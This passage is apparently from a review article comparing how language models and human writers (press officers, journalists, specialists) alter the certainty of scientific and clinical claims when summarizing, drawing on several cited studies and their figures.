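| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7 | 1.5 |
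| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Three of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, on both scientific findings and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano did so only on X-ray sentences. Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on scientific findings, but on X-ray sentences it lowered certainty in about 20% of its rewrites and raised it in about 12%.

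The result for Llama may depend on the scoring method. To check, Belem and colleagues also scored the rewrites with the classifier they had retrained from the work of Wührl and colleagues. It found increases in 11.8% of Llama's X-ray paraphrases and decreases in only 1.2%. This classifier tends to miss increases, so the disagreement is hard to dismiss, although it was trained on scientific findings, not X-ray reports. For the other four models, the two methods broadly agree on direction.

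The mix of sources affects these ratios, because a firm claim has little room to become firmer and a very tentative one has little room to weaken. Belem and colleagues therefore ranked the sources by certainty and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano restated 50% to 75% of the least certain sources more firmly and 20% to 50% of the most certain ones less firmly. On X-ray sentences, the models restated 25% to 30% of the least certain sources more firmly and generally fewer than 16% of the most certain ones less firmly, with Llama again the exception.

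These figures are more useful than the averages to someone reading about tentative research. Four of the five models made heavily hedged findings firmer at least half the time. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the findings that were already among the most confident. One paper used "We show" for its finding that a single meal had a lasting impact, and Gemini changed this to "proves".

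### Larger models

Belem and colleagues then tested larger models from three of the families, using the news task for scientific findings and the paraphrasing task for X-ray sentences. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which each model raised or lowered certainty.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | X-ray: raised | X-ray: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
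| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

On the news task, Claude's total distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Haiku to 55.7% for the larger Opus, almost entirely because Opus increased the certainty of claims less often. Gemini's total rate fell by less than six percentage points between its smaller and larger models, and the larger model's distortions were more skewed towards increased certainty. On X-ray sentences, model size made little difference for Claude, while GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini.

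GPT-5.4's news rewrites were an exception to the general pattern. The model changed certainty in 46.1% of them, slightly more often than the nano version, but weakened twice as many findings as it strengthened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also weakened more X-ray sentences than it strengthened. Most of the models in the study made text sound more certain, but this did not hold for every large model or every task.

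One reason for caution is that GPT-5.4 mini was both the judge and one of the models tested. The retrained classifier also found more decreases than increases in GPT-5.4 mini's news rewrites (16.4% against 10.8%), but this is weak support because the classifier tends to miss increases. The experiments ran between March and May 2026, and all three companies have since released newer models.

### Whole abstracts and reports

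People usually give a model more than one sentence. Belem and colleagues ran a second set of tests on 500 abstracts from five fields and on the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. They chose abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT, so that people would have written them. The models either paraphrased an abstract or summarized it in one sentence, as a researcher might for a literature review. They paraphrased the X-ray findings or explained them for patients in a numbered list.

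Certainty changed in 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims that the judge matched between an abstract and its rewrite, depending on the model, and in 2.0% to 5.0% of the matched sentences from X-ray reports. These rates are much lower than those for single sentences, but changes in the abstracts leaned more heavily toward greater certainty. There, the models raised certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which had done both about equally often on single findings. In the X-ray reports, the ratio of increases to decreases ran from 0.9 (Llama) to 4.6 (Claude).

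Part of the drop probably comes from which sentences the rates count. Belem and colleagues required each X-ray report to contain at least one uncertain sentence, but the rates also include the other sentences, most of which expressed no uncertainty. A claim that the summary omits has no match, so it counts as neither preserved nor distorted.

A low rate per claim can still affect many documents. Suppose an abstract has five matched claims and each has an independent 20% chance of changing. The chance that at least one changes is

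$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The published figures also pool the paraphrases with the one-sentence summaries, so there is no separate rate for the summaries, which are the closest thing in the study to what people ask chatbots for. Belem and colleagues checked the matching procedure less thoroughly than they checked their judge for single sentences, so the strong tilt in abstracts needs confirmation.

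### Hedged diagnoses in clinical notes

Kolagar and Zarcone's *Aligning Uncertainty* (2024), an early study of summaries, used language models to analyse how uncertainty carries over from a text to its summary. Du and colleagues studied the same question in clinical documents, where "possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan and "pneumonia" to treatment.

The benchmark has 200 documents of each of six types, including discharge diagnoses, X-ray and other radiology reports, and pathology reports. The documents average 572 words. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each wrote a short summary of each document for the clinician taking over the patient's care, and separately rewrote the document in plain language for the patient. The table shows the results with the plain prompt, which did not mention uncertainty. The last two columns are percentages of the retained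 claims.

| Task and model | Claim retained | Uncertainty level retained | Rewritten as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician summary, Claude | 55 | 43 | 42 |
| Clinician summary, Gemini | 50 | 46 | 38 |
| Clinician summary, gpt-oss | 53 | 44 | 38 |
| Patient version, Claude | 33 | 34 | 45 |
| Patient version, Gemini | 47 | 39 | 43 |
| Patient version, gpt-oss | 48 | 38 | 43 |

When the models mentioned a claim, they kept its level of uncertainty less than half the time, and they turned about two in five claims into plain assertions. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all source claims that appeared in the summaries with their original level of uncertainty, which is about 23% or 24% for the clinician summaries and between 11% and 18% for the patient versions.

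Du and colleagues may have overcounted omissions in the patient versions. They searched the output for the same term, a grammatical variant of it, or a phrase that a medical dictionary links to the same concept, so an everyday description that isn't in the dictionary would count as an omission.

Partial shifts towards certainty affected only 4% to 6% of the retained claims, and shifts away from certainty affected 1% to 2%. The second figure is so low partly because the benchmark has no level for a plain positive statement such as "the patient has pneumonia". A model could add "may" to every such statement without changing any of the rates.

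### What the negations do to the result

Plain denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", make up about 35% of the benchmark and could substantially raise or lower the headline figure.

Take Gemini's clinician summaries, and suppose that denials make up 35 of every 100 retained claims, as they do in the source. The scoring found that 38 of the 100 became definite and 46 kept their level. There are two extreme cases:

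- **The scoring missed every denial.** If Gemini reworded all 35 denials and the scoring took them for assertions, only 3 of the 65 hedged claims became definite, or about 5%.
- **Every denial kept its level.** In that case all 38 definite claims came from the 65 hedged ones, or 58%. Only 11 of the 65 hedged claims, or 17%, kept their level.

Clinician summaries are probably closer to the second case. Clinicians write tersely, and a phrase like "no pneumonia" contains a word on Du and colleagues' list, so a scoring method that used the list would detect it. If so, two in five understates how often these models made a hedged diagnosis definite.

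The patient versions are harder to interpret because the lists may miss everyday hedges as well as everyday denials. The full list of cues for possibility includes "may be" and "may represent" but not "may have", although a shorter table in the paper gives "may" by itself. If the scoring used the full list, it would miss the hedge in "You may have pneumonia", a likely way for a model to explain a possible diagnosis to a patient. Some of the hedges that appear lost in the patient versions could therefore have been kept in plainer words.

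Du and colleagues released their code and benchmark, so other researchers could calculate the rates for each level. Until someone does, the study is reasonable evidence that models often drop hedges from clinical notes, but "two in five" is not a reliable estimate of how often a hedged diagnosis becomes a definite one.

### Why the two medical results differ

Belem and colleagues found that models changed the certainty of 12.5% to 38.3% of single X-ray sentences and of 2% to 5% of the sentences in whole reports. In Du and colleagues' study, more than half of the claims that the summaries retained did not keep their original level of certainty. The choice of models explains little of this gap, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both studies. It changed the certainty of 29.1% of the X-ray sentences it paraphrased and 20.1% of those it simplified, but did not keep the level of 57% of the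 claims in its clinician summaries and 66% in its patient versions.

The choice of text explains more of the difference. Du and colleagues score only claims with a marker of doubt or denial, and they favoured documents with many different levels of uncertainty. Belem and colleagues include confident sentences in their rates. When they looked only at the least certain quarter of X-ray sentences, the models raised certainty in 25% to 30% of cases, which is closer to two in five.

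The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for hedges. A model that rewrites a single sentence can keep every word of doubt, but one that condenses several hundred words into a short hand-off note has to cut, and each hedge it keeps takes space that could go to a diagnosis or test result.

The metrics probably widen the gap further, because Du and colleagues' lists can miss a hedge that the model has rephrased, while Belem and colleagues' judge may score a small loss as a tie. Du and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, while Belem and colleagues used a more random setting. When Belem and colleagues tried temperature 0 on scientific findings, distortion rose by 9% to 20%.

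Du and colleagues' task is more relevant to a hospital that wants to use a model for hand-off notes, but Belem and colleagues' judge is better supported by evidence. A useful next study would apply that judge to the hand-off summaries, one claim at a time.

### Fewer hedges in the source

A text may also have lost some of its hedges before a model summarizes it. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) counted words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in 44,946 abstracts from four machine-learning conferences, and compared abstracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rate fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%, while the rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed almost the same. For an average abstract of 177 words, that is a change from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

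Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research culture would have increased assertive language as well, and that the selective loss of hedges fits the use of language models in writing. The timing fits, but they did not compare papers written with and without a model. They also cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to their collection and the other abstracts had not changed, the hedge rate in the modified abstracts would have to be

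$$\frac{1.45 - 0.775 \times 1.88}{0.225} \approx 0$$

The models would have had to remove practically every hedge from the abstracts they were used on. Models may well have been used more at these conferences than in computer science generally, especially by 2025, but presumably less in 2023. It seems more likely that language models caused part of the fall and changes in topic or fashion caused the rest. An older trend supports this. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* cites a count that found a decline in hedges between 1997 and 2021 across 2,652 articles from the journal *Science*.

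In the study, Mike Thelwall examined whether abstracts are a misleading guide to how confident authors are. He gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B full articles from eight journals and asked it to rate, from 1 to 10, the strength of the claim about the main result in each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion. About 14,000 articles had a rating for all three sections. The discussion had the lowest average in six journals, while the three sections scored about the same in the humanities and social science journals.

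This matters for tools that summarize only the abstract because the full paper is behind a paywall. Such a tool could match the abstract's certainty exactly and still sound more confident than the authors do in their discussion. But the model in this study had the whole article each time, and it rated the claims without summarizing them. The study shows a possible cause of overconfident summaries but does not measure how often summaries are overconfident for this reason.

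### News, law and intelligence

Outside science and medicine, researchers have mostly measured faults other than restating tentative claims as firm ones. The closest test in journalism is a small one in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States and asked the kind of questions a reporter might. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained something the documents did not support.

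Few of these errors were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools added their own interpretation or stated tentative or attributed claims as fact. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Removing the attribution has a similar effect to removing a hedge, because the reader no longer knows that the claim is one person's view. Hagar and colleagues do not report how many errors were of this kind, and only one of them annotated the answers.

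A much larger audit had more favourable results but did not measure hedging. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, collected 41,331 summaries of news articles from the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. In the average summary, the source supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The rest contained something that the source neither supported nor contradicted. When Xia and colleagues read 90 summaries closely, they traced most inaccuracies to imprecise rewording or added background. A sentence that dropped the source's "allegedly" could have been counted as imprecise rewording or as supported.

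*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests models on the work of Korean courts. Its error analysis covers invented reasoning and the omission of important parts of a ruling. One model accepted a summary stating that the Supreme Court had upheld a lower court's reasoning, when the Supreme Court had rejected it. That error is more serious than a missing hedge, but it is not evidence of how models treat a court's qualified statements.

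Reports on emergencies often contain provisional figures, so they are a natural place to test whether summarizers drop hedges. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 reports by humanitarian organizations with 261 that models wrote from social media posts about the same five disasters. The models' reports gave the date, the issuing organization and its authority less often, for every disaster and judging model. Social media posts rarely contain those details, so the models mostly omitted them because they were missing from the input.

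Kumar had also meant to look at hedged figures, which were among the things to record when analysing the human reports. But the resulting notes were scattered over several small groups, and only the 25 most widespread groups were kept. The final list of 15 kinds of information does not include hedging, so the scores do not reflect whether a report marked a death toll as unconfirmed.

Intelligence analysts routinely attach confidence levels to their judgments. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed research on models in this field and found no system that fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which includes traceable claims and calibrated confidence levels. In one of the reviewed studies, models could draft structured reports but did poorly when they had to identify an attacker from ambiguous evidence and say how confident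 a reader should be. That task tested the models' own judgment, and a model that fails it might still copy an analyst's "low confidence" correctly.

*On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) proposed comparing models' errors with those that arise as information passes from person to person through a large bureaucracy. Without that baseline, an agency that knows a model's error rate still can't tell whether using the model would make its reports better or worse.

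## What human intermediaries do, and how models compare

Press officers, journalists and office staff also change claims as they pass them on, so a model's error rate is hard to judge without comparing it with theirs. The best figures for people come from health news, where researchers can compare the journal article, press release and news story about the same study.

### From journal article to news story

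Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected the 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued on health-related studies in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for advice more direct than the article's, causal claims stronger than those the article made from correlational data, and claims about people that went beyond what the article said about research on animals, cells or simulations.

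They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" ranks at the top. A writer can therefore move a claim up the scale by turning a correlation into a cause or by dropping a hedge, and the published rates do not separate the two.

In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) repeated the work with 534 press releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*, and 582 news stories. The table gives the percentage of texts that went further than the journal article. It omits animal research for the journal sample because too few of those press releases were exaggerated.

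| Type of claim and source of press release | Press releases | News, after an exaggerated press release | News, after other press releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, universities | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| Causal claims, universities | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| Claims about people, universities | 36 | 86 | 10 |
| Advice, journals | 23 | 46 | 25 |
| Causal claims, journals | 21 | 80 | 26 |

Both papers express the difference between the last two columns as an odds ratio, which is one group's odds divided by another's. For causal claims in the university sample:

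$$\frac{0.81 / 0.19}{0.18 / 0.82} \approx \frac{4.3}{0.22} \approx 19$$

Exaggeration was about four and a half times as likely after an exaggerated press release (81% against 18%), but its odds were about 20 times as high. The published odds ratio is 19.7, and rounding probably explains the small difference from the 19.4 that these percentages give. The two ratios are close only when the event is rare in both groups.

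Both papers conclude that press releases are the main source of exaggeration in the news. The university figures support this. Multiplying the rates by the number of stories in each group suggests that about seven in ten exaggerated causal claims in the news followed an already exaggerated press release. The journal figures support it less well, since the share was a little over half for causal claims and only about a quarter for advice. Journalists may have added the rest of the exaggerated advice themselves or taken it from another source, such as a university's own press release about the same paper.

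### Caveats in press releases

The 2016 study also tracked caveats in the combined university and journal samples. Only 15% of the press releases that gave explicit advice included a caveat about it, and only 14% of those about correlational research included one about the causal claim. When a press release had a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of the resulting news stories had one too, compared with 10% when it did not. The figures for advice were 47% and 8.5%.

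Sumner and colleagues take this as good news, because it shows that journalists do not routinely ignore caveats. But more than half of the stories still left the caveat out, even though the press release had supplied it. (The paper gives the odds ratio for causal caveats as 9.5 in the abstract and 7.6 in the results. The percentages fit 7.6.)

These studies have limits as a baseline for models. They are observational, so a press release and a news story might both exaggerate because of something in the article. The researchers did not judge whether a stronger claim was justified. The published rates also count only exaggeration and leave out claims that press officers made more cautious, so they can't show whether people strengthen claims more often than they weaken them.

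### Weaker evidence on lost hedges

Brechman, Lee and Cappella (2009), in *Lost in Translation?*, compared 23 press releases about genetics and cancer-related outcomes with 71 news stories that followed. The news stories showed no clear trend toward making genes sound more decisive than they are, which earlier researchers had accused journalists of doing. The press releases already left out qualifying details and used simplifications such as "fat gene". Sumner and colleagues point out that the study did not compare the press releases with the journal articles, so it can't show whether the press releases went further than the scientists had.

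Wührl and colleagues come closer to measuring lost hedges, because their raters scored certainty separately from causality, generality and sensationalism. They found that people change findings in these ways even when the overall content of the report matches the paper. Each kind of misreporting was more common in tweets than in science news.

Pei and Jurgens's work can't settle whether news sounds more or less certain than papers, because their classifiers could get the direction wrong. When Belem and colleagues used those classifiers to judge which of two texts sounded more certain, most of the correlations with human judgments were close to zero or negative.

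Belem and colleagues write that the media inflate around 30% of human-written scientific findings, citing Brechman and colleagues, Wührl and colleagues, and the 2016 study of press releases. That figure is a poor baseline for how often people drop hedges, because Brechman and colleagues reported no clear trend towards stronger claims in the news, and the 2016 study measured advice and causal claims, not certainty in general.

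### Retelling

A finding can also pass through more than two or three intermediaries. In 2006, a trial reported that a diet with less fat and more fruit, vegetables and grains had little effect on the incidence of certain diseases in women aged 50 to 79. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) recount how successive press releases and news stories left out the participants' age and sex, the particular diet and the particular diseases, until the news was overwhelmingly reporting that food had little to do with health.

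Cases like this are hard to study after the fact, because nobody knows which reporters read the trial itself and which read other reporters' stories. Psychologists have long used a laboratory version instead. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described a method called serial reproduction. One person reads a passage and later writes it down from memory, a second person reads that version and does the same, and so on. When people retold his best-known passage, the Native American story "The War of the Ghosts", they shortened it and replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones. Across his materials, names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and people sometimes reversed the opinions and conclusions in a passage.

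Bartlett mostly described these changes and did not count them. His participants also worked from memory, while a model has access to the source text when it writes a summary.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues let people keep the text, so they didn't have to rely on memory. They chose 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* on vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition, each about 2,000 characters long. One crowdworker cut an abstract to about 1,000 characters. Another cut that summary to 500, and later workers cut it to 250, 125 and then 64. Each abstract went through eight such chains.

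For the control summaries, workers condensed the original abstract directly to each of the five lengths. At 64 characters, both control and chain summaries lose information because they are short, but a chain summary also loses information because its writer never saw the abstract. The difference between the two shows the effect of the chain alone.

A separate group of workers then judged whether each summary kept, blurred, omitted or contradicted particular facts about the participants, the treatment, the outcomes and the conclusion. The chain summaries did worse than the controls overall, and the gap was largest for the conclusion, which they represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often at a given length. The chains preserved less important facts better. Of the facts kept in full in the chains' 64-character summaries, 29% were about the participants and 4% were conclusions,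 compared with 14% and 13% in the controls.

One chain of summaries began with a paper on coffee. Coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. As writers shortened the summaries, they made this adjustment harder to follow and eventually dropped it, so the last summary contradicted the paper's conclusion.

When the previous summary in the chain was the best of its group, the next writer usually kept facts at least as well as someone working from the abstract, except for the conclusion and the main description of the treatment. This may be because laypeople can condense a plain 500-character summary more easily than a technical abstract. Workers who did well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts than low scorers when they summarized the abstract, but the difference was not significant in the chains,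 where an expert can't restore what an earlier writer removed.

Summaries that kept more of the abstract's key terms lost fewer facts in the later steps than equally good summaries that paraphrased them. This suggests that keeping the original terms helps preserve a finding through retelling, though the number of key terms is only a rough measure of paraphrasing.

The experiment tracked facts rather than hedges, so a summary that changed "may reduce" to "reduces" could have kept a fact's essence and scored well. Belem and colleagues, who also ran chains of model rewrites, note that earlier work on science communication had not isolated what happens to certainty when people repeat the same rewriting task.

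### Uncertainty absorption in organizations

A claim can also lose its uncertainty inside an organization without anyone exaggerating. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption. It occurs when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence.

Suppose a sales analyst has four weak months of orders, two regional reports with missing data and a customer survey that suggests stronger demand. The analyst weighs these up and tells the finance department that demand will fall by 5%. Finance puts the 5% in the budget, and the factory manager reads it and cuts production. The manager may doubt the number but has nothing to check it against, because the analyst didn't mention the survey or the missing data.

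March and Simon argued, in part, that condensing information gives people power. Those who receive a summary have to trust whoever wrote it, so the analyst has a large influence on the factory's output without having any authority over it. Some absorption of uncertainty is unavoidable, because managers who reread every survey would have little time for other work.

This differs from dropping a hedge. Even if the analyst had written that demand will "probably" fall and finance had copied the word, the factory manager would still not know that the doubt came from a conflicting survey, or that a phone call to two regional offices might resolve it. Uncertainty absorption is mainly a loss of caveats, so a count of hedges would miss it.

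March and Simon's idea describes well what a one-sentence summary does to a research paper, whether a person or a model writes it. But their book explains the process without measuring how often it happens. A company would still need to find out how often its own staff pass on conclusions that are firmer than the evidence before it could say whether a model does worse.

### Expert summaries and model summaries

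Two studies applied the same measure to people and models. In one, Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarize research for other specialists. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", a common misreading of an odds ratio. How many times more likely the models were to draw broad conclusions depends on how common such conclusions were in the expert summaries. The table shows what an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean for three hypothetical rates in the expert summaries.

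| Expert summaries with a broad conclusion | Model summaries with a broad conclusion | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 |

All three are large differences, but none is fivefold.

The pooled figure also doesn't show how much the models varied. The odds ratios below, converted from the paper's regression coefficients, compare the models with the experts.

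| Model | Odds ratio against expert summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, developers' interface | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT-4, three separate tests | 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 29 |

Four hundred of the 600 model summaries came from some version of GPT-4 Turbo, so the 4.85 figure mostly reflects a model that was already old when the paper appeared. The paper did not test any version of Claude.

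The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. The odds ratio was about 1.3, but the estimate is imprecise, and the paper's standard error is consistent with anything from slightly lower odds to more than double the odds.

The comparison is not controlled, because the experts and the models had different tasks. The experts wrote for doctors, in a publication with its own editors and conventions. The models received a request for a summary, with no stated reader. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a model told to write as a specialist might generalize less, and that press officers, who have more reason to attract attention, might generalize more than these experts did.

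Tense is probably the bigger problem, since Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from past to present as a broader claim. They note that top medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results. If the *Journal Watch* writers followed that convention, it would partly explain why they scored well. A model that wrote "aspirin is less effective" where a specialist wrote "aspirin was less effective" would look much worse, even if both had kept the patient group and the time limit. A recount that ignored tense would show how much of the gap comes from omitting limits that readers need.

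The selection of articles is less of a concern for the fairness of the comparison, since the experts and the models summarized the same 100. But it limits how far the result extends, because these were clinical studies that a specialist publication had thought worth summarizing, and experts may be less careful with other kinds of research.

### Human news and model news

Belem and colleagues had models rewrite 397 scientific findings as news, then ran their judge on the sentences that human writers had published about the same findings. Certainty differed from the paper in 23.9% of the human versions, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the five models in the main test. The lowest rate among the larger models they also tried was 39.5%, so every model tested on this task changed certainty more often than the human writers did.

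Belem and colleagues call this a check on magnitude, not a controlled comparison. One reason for caution is that they filtered the human sentences but did not filter the models' rewrites in the same way. The dataset pairs each finding with a news sentence and includes people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well the two match. Belem and colleagues kept only pairs rated at least 4. This makes sense for choosing findings to rewrite, but it also removes the human versions that strayed furthest from the source. The 23.9% is therefore probably lower than the rate for science news as a whole.

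The model was given a single sentence, but a journalist could also have read the full paper, a press release or an interview with the scientist, any of which might justify a firmer or more cautious sentence than the one in the dataset. The model also had to fit everything into one sentence, while a journalist could put the caveat in the next paragraph, where this comparison would miss it. Journalists also chose which finding to report, with a particular readership and editor in mind, whereas the model rewrote whatever sentence it received.

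Some of these differences make the human writers look better and others make them look worse, and there is no good way to work out their net effect from the published figures. Belem and colleagues also do not report whether the human changes added caution or certainty. If half of the 23.9% added caution, the human writers would look quite different from Claude or Gemini, which mostly added certainty.

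Most of the models' changes were slight, but Belem and colleagues do not report how large the human changes were. So the models may make many more small changes than journalists do and about the same number of large ones, or more of both.

The comparison makes it less likely that the models simply picked up the average habits of science journalists. If they had, they should have changed certainty about as often as science journalists do. Even allowing for the filter, a gap of 20 to 50 percentage points is hard to explain by imitation alone. In a better test, human writers and models would get the same findings and instructions, and a judge would score both without knowing which was which. Belem and colleagues suggest a matched study along these lines.

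### Direction and frequency

People and models both report associations as causes and drop explicit limits on who or what a finding covers. Their changes to the wording can be almost identical. In an example from the 2016 study of press releases, "might increase" becomes "boosts", much as a model turns "provide evidence" into "have discovered".

The direction of changes in certainty is better documented for models than for people. Belem and colleagues counted both increases and decreases, and found more increases for most models but not all. The large studies of press releases counted only exaggeration, and the small study of genetics news found no clear trend. It seems likely that people who write about science tend to strengthen claims, since exaggeration was common and the studies were not limited to famous scandals. But these figures are not enough to calculate a human ratio of increases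 to decreases and compare it with a model's.

Frequency is even harder to compare. The 33% figure for university press releases counts those that open with exaggerated causal claims, while the 75% figure for a model counts changes in certainty in either direction, many of them slight, in a single rewritten sentence. The two figures therefore don't show that models are more than twice as bad. Only the two direct comparisons use the same measure for models and humans. Both favour the human writers, but both have problems that could account for part of the gap. On present evidence, it is more likely than not that the tested models changed claims more often than careful specialist writers do. There is much less reason to think they were worse than an ordinary university press office.

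### How much writers differ

Science reporting is less varied than one might expect from the thousands of people who write it. Their errors can therefore be repeated widely, as one might expect of errors from a single model that answers millions of requests. *When Medical News Comes from Press Releases* (Taylor, Long and colleagues, 2015) found 312 news reports about one paper, which had shown a modest link between processed meat and pancreatic cancer. The content of more than 85% of them appeared to come from three sources: the journal's press release, a BBC story and an article on the health website NHS Choices. Many reports were copies with few or no edits, and most did not name their source.

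The three sources differed widely in quality. NHS Choices met 10 of the study's 11 criteria for good reporting, while the journal's press release met 5. So what readers learned about processed meat depended largely on which source their newspaper had copied. The proportion of inflated claims in press releases also varied by university, from 11% to 50% in the 2014 study.

Models also differ greatly from one another, with odds ratios from 2 to 29 against the same experts. The tendency is steadier within one model. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference when they repeated their tests of abstract summaries. Someone who asks the same chatbot about twenty papers may therefore get the same slant each time, and so may its other users. A newspaper reader who follows twenty stories will probably read several writers, even if many of them worked from press releases.

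A model's tendency to exaggerate can affect its summaries of every study that users ask about, while an exaggerated press release affects the coverage of only one. But a developer can correct the tendency in all of those summaries at once, and no university press office can correct the releases of other offices.

### Motives that a model does not share

Human writers can gain from a stronger claim. Sumner and colleagues attribute exaggeration to universities' growing culture of competition and self-promotion and to the pressure on journalists to produce more in less time. They place most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually help draft university press releases and have to approve them. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own press releases contained exaggeration.

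Exaggeration may not win press releases more news coverage. In the university sample, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, but the difference was not significant. Among journal press releases, 34% of those with exaggerated advice led to news, compared with 53% of the rest. Press releases with a caveat on a causal claim made the news 63% of the time, compared with 47% for those without one. These are correlations, and press officers may have been more willing to include caveats when a study was sure to attract attention anyway.

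Much human exaggeration may not be deliberate. Sumner and colleagues found no evidence of conscious hype behind the small changes they measured, and suggest that people may make them when trying to write shorter, more direct sentences. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists generalize from their samples automatically, often without noticing that they have gone beyond the evidence.

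A model has no grant to win or front page to reach, but it can still be told to be brief and clear, which can lead people to overstate too. The difference in motives matters more for correcting overstatement. A press officer who learns that caveats don't reduce coverage has a reason to include them next time. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that press releases contained fewer causal overstatements after academics had studied health news. A model has no stake in coverage, so the same evidence won't change how it writes unless someone changes its training or instructions.

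## Why a model drops a qualifier

A language model doesn't gain from a stronger claim the way a press officer may, so it must drop hedges because of its task or its training. The main possible causes are pressure to shorten, the conventions of a genre, the model's own assessment of a claim, failure to recognize hedges, difficulty in choosing equivalent ones, and training that rewards confident answers. Several could operate at once. Most of the evidence concerns hedges, so it may not apply to scope qualifiers or caveats.

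### Pressure to shorten

A sentence still makes sense without "may" or "the evidence suggests", so these words are easy to cut when shortening a text. If shortening were the only reason models drop hedges, rewrites as long as their sources would keep them.

Belem and colleagues fitted a regression to their single-sentence rewrites that predicted increases in certainty from the change in length, accounting for the model and for how close the rewrite stayed to the source's meaning. Increases were more likely in shorter rewrites (a coefficient of −0.96 for length). Rewriting a finding as news also made an increase more likely, even after these adjustments (0.74).

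They also analyzed separately the rewrites within one word of the source's length. In the news task, about 45% to 55% of several models' length-matched rewrites sounded more certain than the source. The highest rates in the main test, which included news rewrites of any length, were just under 50%, so matching the length did little to reduce the effect. Lack of room is also a poor explanation when a model adds material. Qwen3 8B changed "provide evidence" to "Researchers have discovered", then added "offering new hope for advanced healing therapies".

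Shortening probably matters more in real summaries, because these source sentences averaged only 29 words and left little to cut. But it doesn't look like the main cause in clinical notes either. In Du and colleagues' tests, models turned about as many claims into unhedged assertions in plain-language versions for patients as in short summaries for clinicians. The scoring may have missed some everyday hedges in the patient versions, though.

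### The conventions of a genre

If models learn how each kind of text expresses certainty, their changes should depend on the kind of text a user requests. The higher rates for news than for paraphrases fit this. Belem and colleagues note that science journalists tend to favour confident language, academic authors routinely hedge, and radiologists use set phrases for different degrees of doubt, such as "cannot exclude" and "most consistent with". A model may apply these habits however certain the source is.

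The lower rates for X-ray sentences are also consistent with genre conventions, but Belem and colleagues offer another explanation. A scientific finding is a general claim, and a model may have seen similar claims in firmer words during training. It has never seen a description of this patient's lungs, so it has fewer familiar phrases to substitute. Researchers could test this with findings published after a model's training ended. The model should distort these less often than older findings if familiar wording is the cause, whereas genre conventions should affect both equally.

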